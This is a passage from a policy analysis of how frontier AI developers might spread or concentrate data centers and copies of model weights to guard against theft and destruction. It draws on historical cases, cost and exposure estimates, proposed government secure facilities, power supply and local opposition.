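A rule for new sites would take effect much sooner in AI than it did in manufacturing, though. If a developer's capacity doubles every seven months, as capacity at the largest single site has, half its chips will be at new sites or expansions after seven months, and three-quarters after 14. American manufacturing would have needed decades to reach those shares.

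Model weights can be copied to another site over a network, but each copy gives a spy another chance to steal the whole model. Dispersing factories meant building new plants, and it did not create the same risk of losing an entire industry to one theft. Truman could therefore weigh dispersal mainly against lost efficiency.

### State data abroad

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law barred state bodies from keeping their data in public clouds, so the government used servers in its own buildings. Parliament changed the law on February 17, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia then attacked government networks with software that erases data and fired a cruise missile at a government data center.

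Ukraine copied its records to data centers elsewhere in Europe. In June 2022, Microsoft reported that officials had moved many of the central government's most important systems within ten weeks, and that the company had committed $107 million of free services to the effort. Amazon sent rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices, which staff filled with land, tax and population records and other data. By the end of the year, Amazon put the total at about 10 petabytes, which would take about three months to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

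The evacuation largely worked, and the Ukrainian state kept running without depending on any one building surviving. It succeeded partly because parliament acted in time to let data be moved abroad. By contrast, some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf still could not legally send their data abroad when drones hit the data centers in 2026.

However, distance did not protect the records from hackers. In December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia shut down dozens of Justice Ministry registers, and the government needed about a month to restore them. A hacking group claimed that it had also deleted backup copies in Poland. Even if that claim was false, an attacker with administrator access can delete a distant copy as easily as a local one. This is another reason to put backups of model weights under separate administrators.

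Estonia had prepared in peacetime. It keeps many official records only in digital form, and in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks hit its government, banks and media. In June 2017, it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to create what the two countries called the first data embassy, a set of Estonian servers in a Luxembourg government data center. The agreement gives the servers protection similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter or search the space without Estonia's consent. Estonia chose ten important registers for it, including those for population, land and businesses. Using space in an existing data center is far cheaper than building one. Estonia has not had to rely on the arrangement in a war.

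For AI, a data embassy could reduce the risk that a foreign host government lawfully demands access. Saudi Arabia proposed something similar in a 2025 draft law, which would let data centers in the kingdom operate under another country's laws. But a treaty cannot stop a host from spying, and Estonia accepted that risk for data such as its land register. A stolen land register may harm the people named in it but gives the thief no new capability, so a government can make several copies fairly safely. This is not true of frontier weights, which would give a thief new capabilities.

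State registers also need little computing power, so Ukraine could run its systems on cloud companies' existing capacity, an option that a developer would not have after losing a large campus.

### The pattern in these cases

| Asset | Main danger | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material at Livermore | Theft | Move it to fewer sites | Complete after five years |
| American defense plants | Bombing | Spread out new plants | Partial, with the old centers still growing |
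| Ukrainian state data | Missiles and erasure | Copy it abroad | Main systems moved in ten weeks |
| Estonian registers | Invasion and cyberattack | Keep a copy abroad | Not tested by war |

In all four cases, the government consolidated what it feared losing to thieves and dispersed what it feared losing to destruction. Cases this different cannot establish a rule, and at Livermore guarding costs were as strong a motive as theft. Plutonium is better evidence because the United States both consolidates and disperses it, depending on whether it worries more about theft or destruction. It gathers its surplus plutonium at a few guarded sites, but sends warheads containing plutonium to sea on submarines so that some would survive an attack.

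How well each plan worked depended on how hard its assets were to move. Ukraine could copy files in weeks, Livermore needed five years to pack and ship its material, and the United States never seriously tried to move its existing factories.

Weights don't fit neatly into this pattern, because they attract thieves as plutonium does but can be copied as easily as a land register. That makes dispersal easy but not safe. The history therefore supports keeping usable copies of the newest weights in few places and backing them up in a form that a thief cannot use. Chips are more like the factories of 1951, and a developer or government that wants them farther apart will have to rely mainly on where it builds new sites.

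## Mixed arrangements that assign workloads to different sites

A developer can train its most capable models and use them internally at a few heavily secured sites, serve the public from a larger number of sites, and store protected backups elsewhere. This arrangement protects models well while they stay inside the company, but much less once they go on sale, because developers and their cloud partners then tend to copy the weights to many more data centers.

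### Which work belongs where

The table applies the earlier risk estimates to seven kinds of work. The number of sites for each is a judgment, since no official standard sets it.

| Work | Weights needed | Harm if stolen | Harm if interrupted | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the newest model | Full copy and snapshots | Very high | Days of lost work if another site can continue, otherwise months | One secured site per run, and a second that can take over |
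| Internal use of unreleased models | Full copy | Very high | Slower research | The same two secured sites |
| Public service, newest model | Full copy at every site | High, falling over three to ten months | Customers notice at once | Two to four well-guarded sites at first |
| Public service, older models | Full copy at every site | Low once an open-weight model matches them | Small, since other sites can take over | Many ordinary sites |
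| Experiments on small models | None | Low, apart from techniques in the code | Low | Anywhere with spare chips |
| Government and emergency use | Full copy of a fixed version | Very high | Possibly very high | One or two sealed sites of the kind RAND has designed |
| Backups | Encrypted copy and a divided key | Low unless a thief collects enough shares | None while a main copy survives | About five small vaults under separate control |

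Internal use of models belongs at the same sites as training because it uses the same unreleased weights. Brookings also groups the two when describing which overseas facilities carry the most strategic risk.

Older models at ordinary sites also give the developer a backup after a disaster. If a fire closes a site that runs the newest model, the developer can send the overflow traffic to the previous model. Customers get weaker answers for a while, but the developer doesn't have to copy the newest weights to a less secure building.

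Sites, like models, can move down the table as they age. Once a secured campus's chips are too old for training, it can serve the public. Moving a site up is much harder, because a developer cannot quickly add shielding or replace a landlord. A developer that doesn't know how many secured sites it will need in 2030 might therefore build the features that are hardest to add later into one or two more campuses than it needs to secure now.

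The boundary between the two kinds of site depends on software. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building an "orchestration layer" that assigns work to different chips across its cloud suppliers. Such a program could keep the newest weights at certain sites, but a hacker or a mistaken setting could send them to others. It would be safer if the ordinary sites also had no way to get the key to decrypt them.

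### Anthropic as a test case

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By October 2026, the New Carlisle campus alone had more than two-thirds of that capacity, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that the campus's capacity will more than double by early 2028. The campus is therefore large enough to be the secured training site, but Amazon owns the chips and would have to agree to the necessary changes.

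The models that would move there are the ones Anthropic is training or has not yet released. Guarding Mythos 5.2 separately would achieve little, even though Anthropic gives it only to organizations it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which anyone can use. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse, but a thief with its weights could run them without any safeguards outside the model and try to train away the rest.

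Separating training from answering queries would also waste some capacity. New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers in three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*). Most of its chips answered queries, and Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening, when there were fewer queries. Suppose users need all of a 1,000 MW campus for half the day and 600 MW for the other half. If training moves elsewhere, 400 MW is idle half the time, which averages 200 MW, or about $7.6 billion of equipment.

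The developer could fill those hours with experiments on small models. There may be enough such experiments, since Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. But some of those experiments presumably needed frontier weights and would have to move too.

Cloud contracts are a smaller obstacle to moving work to secured sites than they seem. Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers their minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean points out, so moving work would not reduce what it owes them. But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Global Data Center Hub, and while that lasts, it can use any capacity it frees to serve them. If demand fell, it would be paying for both secured sites and unused capacity at ordinary ones.

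Finding secured capacity is harder. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a decision in December 2026 would produce a site between December 2027 and June 2028, even without the extra construction that high security requires. The best candidates are probably the data centers that others are building specifically for Anthropic. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a venture with Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC to develop such sites, initially in the United States. Anthropic can ask for vaults and secure entrances during the design stage, although its partners will own the buildings.

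Some of a developer's compute supply suits only less sensitive work. Willison (2026) quotes a May SpaceX filing that describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus campuses. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX also develops competing models, so a developer would be unwise to rely on such a site as its only backup for a long training run. A developer also cannot count every chip that runs its models as a reserve. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

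### When the newest model goes on sale

The main objection to a mixed arrangement is that the best weights don't stay at the secured sites for long. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use and gave it to selected organizations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public model of the same class less than three months later. In November, it released the restricted and public versions of 5.2 on the same day, and Microsoft offered both on its own platform that day (Microsoft, 2026).

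Customers also want the model in particular places. AWS (2026) advertises "regional data residency" for Fable 5 on its Bedrock service, which lets a customer keep its data in a chosen region. If the model has to process the data there, the weights must be there too. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes Anthropic's Google chips as part of Google's distributed network of data centers. These sources show strong commercial pressure to put the weights in more buildings, but they don't show how many buildings hold them, because a cloud company can forward queries to a distant site.

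Suppose the developer uses a model internally for two months before release, and its value to a thief then falls steadily to zero over six months. We can estimate how much protection remains by counting each site's exposure in points. A month holding the model at full value counts as one point, and a month holding it at half value counts as half a point.

| Where the full weights are | Before release | After release | Total exposure |
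|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites throughout | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Two sites until release, then ten | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Two sites until three months after release, then ten | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Two sites throughout | 4 | 6 | 10 |

With an immediate worldwide release, the mixed arrangement removes about a third of the exposure. Waiting three months before adding the other eight sites removes two-thirds. Making the two secured sites ten times as hard to steal from would help less than waiting. It would lower the figure in the second row from 34 to 25, because 24 of those 34 points come from the eight ordinary sites.

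A developer can sell a model worldwide without copying it to data centers around the world. Singapore is about 15,000 km from New Carlisle, so a signal through fiber needs at least 150 milliseconds for the round trip. Someone who waits 30 seconds for a long answer would hardly notice that delay, but a spoken conversation would feel slower, and an AI agent that exchanges 200 messages in sequence with a computer in Singapore would lose at least 30 seconds. Rules about where data may go can be a bigger obstacle than distance because they can exclude a customer altogether.

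The delay would still be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If serving the newest model from two sites for three months cost the company 10% of that, the delay would cost about $1.2 billion per release. At a 2% annual risk of theft per site, it would reduce the chance of a full-value theft by about three percentage points, which is worth the money if such a theft would do at least $40 billion of damage.

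Developers already attach special rules to their strongest models. Anthropic designates Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", which according to AWS (2026) brings extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever a company offers the model. That designation could also include a list of approved sites. The objection doesn't apply to a model that a developer never sells, such as one it keeps to automate its own research. For such a model, two secured sites can provide nearly all the protection that siting can offer.

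### Government plans for secure sites

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies are unlikely to build an extremely secure AI data center without government support, and proposes three stages:

1. Federal agencies study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, including whether they could convert existing buildings.
2. The Defense or Energy Department funds small pilots that run models but don't train them from scratch. The pilots would test equipment, handle sensitive government work, and take in any model that turns out after training to need emergency protection.
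3. The government and companies build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships would run them in the way that contractors run the national laboratories.

The order is sensible because running a finished model at SL5 is easier than training one. But the emergency service would help only if the developer moved the model before anyone stole it and then deleted all other copies. The budget also limits the number of sites. At ordinary commercial prices, $40 billion buys about one gigawatt of capacity, before the cost of any shielding. Several developers would probably have to share each full-scale facility, which would make it a more valuable target than any of their own facilities.

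Official work has focused on standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, under a heading about military and intelligence use. NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, responds to that call and was open for comment until September 25, 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the draft is voluntary for companies but that federal contracts may eventually require its measures, as happened with earlier NIST publications.

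The draft gives no advice on how many sites to use or where to put them. The closest it comes is a short passage on training across several data centers, which it says overcomes local limits on power and cooling and tolerates faults. It warns that attackers could intercept or alter traffic between sites, because the links expose internal networks to public infrastructure. However, its own example, Microsoft's network of dedicated fiber, is less exposed to public infrastructure. The section on solutions does not address these links specifically, though elsewhere the draft notes that some high-security data centers can limit how fast data enters and leaves.

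The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding rules for things such as training snapshots, which it treats as portable copies of the model. Its analysis covers only training centers with one owner and one tenant, so a developer with a mixed arrangement also needs a standard for shared and rented inference sites and a rule for when a model may move between the two kinds of site.

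Brookings is working on the international version of that rule. In an August 2026 paper, it asks which workloads can go to which countries and under what conditions. It plans to compare the type of computing, the host country's laws and interests, who owns and controls the site, and which weaknesses contracts or technology could fix. It intends to publish the framework in stages over nine months, until about May 2027. Until then, based on the table above, a cautious starting point would be to allow older models and small experiments in most friendly countries, place single shares of a divided key in several of them, and keep unreleased models at home.

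### Federal land

The US government is also offering land. w.media's *US government picks Savannah River Site for 1 GW AI data center* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and has since selected four. One is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which the department also chose to handle its surplus plutonium. w.media's *US DOE partners with Brookfield, NextEra* describes a $100 billion private campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium.

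OpenAI plans a campus on similar land in southern Ohio. ConstructConnect reports that it will occupy private and federal property around the former Portsmouth enrichment plant, with the first phase due in 2028. The widely publicized figure of 10 gigawatts is for new power generation, meant to support 8 gigawatts of AI computing.

Former nuclear sites have plenty of space, and some have experienced guard forces nearby. But officials have mostly promoted these projects for other reasons. The Department of Energy (DOE) says the Ohio lease speeds up construction and that the builder, SB Energy, will help pay to clean up the site. Newsday also cites jobs, surplus electricity and research, including for national security. The government could require a given security level in such leases, which would cost it far less than building its own campus, but it would first need a finished standard to put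 in the contract.

The US government already builds secure computing centers for its own work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a project for a classified facility of about 329,000 square feet. That experience could help with Nevo's pilots, although a center for classified data analysis doesn't have to serve millions of customers.

### Power and local opposition

A secured site must be located where there is enough electricity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026) puts the cost of the Ohio campus's power plant at $33 billion and its transmission lines at $4.2 billion. If those figures cover the whole project, power adds less than $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, compared with about $38 billion for the chips and buildings. The wait for power matters more than its price. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years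 in parts of the United States, even though the country is among the fastest at supplying power to new sites.

A mixed arrangement suits scarce power fairly well. A developer can serve the public from sites with 100 or 200 MW connections, wherever it finds them, and save the rare gigawatt connections for training. But commitments to a site can last a long time. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements run for 20 years, while its leases on Broadcom equipment run for five. A company that picks a site for its security in 2026 may still be paying for electricity there in 2046, after replacing the chips several times.

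Neighbors can also stop a project. According to Brookings, communities object to how much electricity, water and land data centers use, how they affect local power prices and how few jobs they create. Some counties have already paused construction, and legislators from both parties are advancing statewide pauses in some states. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in most local ballot measures. Only places where people cared enough to hold a vote had one, so the results don't show how an average town would decide.

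Opposition makes dispersal take more work. If each proposal has an even chance of approval, a developer needs two attempts on average to get one campus and 20 to get ten. But a very large campus may have worse odds than a small one because it affects water and power more. Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, which addresses one complaint. Building on federal land may require fewer local permits, so opposition could push the largest campuses toward the same few government sites, concentrating computing for reasons unrelated to security.

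### Who pays for the protection

Companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others, and Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo's example is Google DeepMind's plan to use only SL2 security, which is meant to stop skilled individuals, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. DeepMind may have raised that level since.

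The three-month delay costs the developer $1.2 billion and reduces the chance of theft by three percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $15 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the delay saves the developer an average of $450 million. That is less than the delay costs, so the developer will probably not wait. Society as a whole, including the developer, saves an average of $1.95 billion, which is more than the delay costs, so society would want the developer to wait.

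The government could compensate the developer for lost revenue, but it would have to estimate how much was lost. A rule that applied to every developer would cost the government less and remove the developer's disadvantage against domestic competitors, though foreign rivals could still release their models sooner. Contract requirements are the easiest to introduce, because agencies can refuse to buy from sites that don't meet them. But they would protect only the copies of the model used for government work, leaving the same weights exposed at the developer's other sites, unless the contract covered every site that holds the model.
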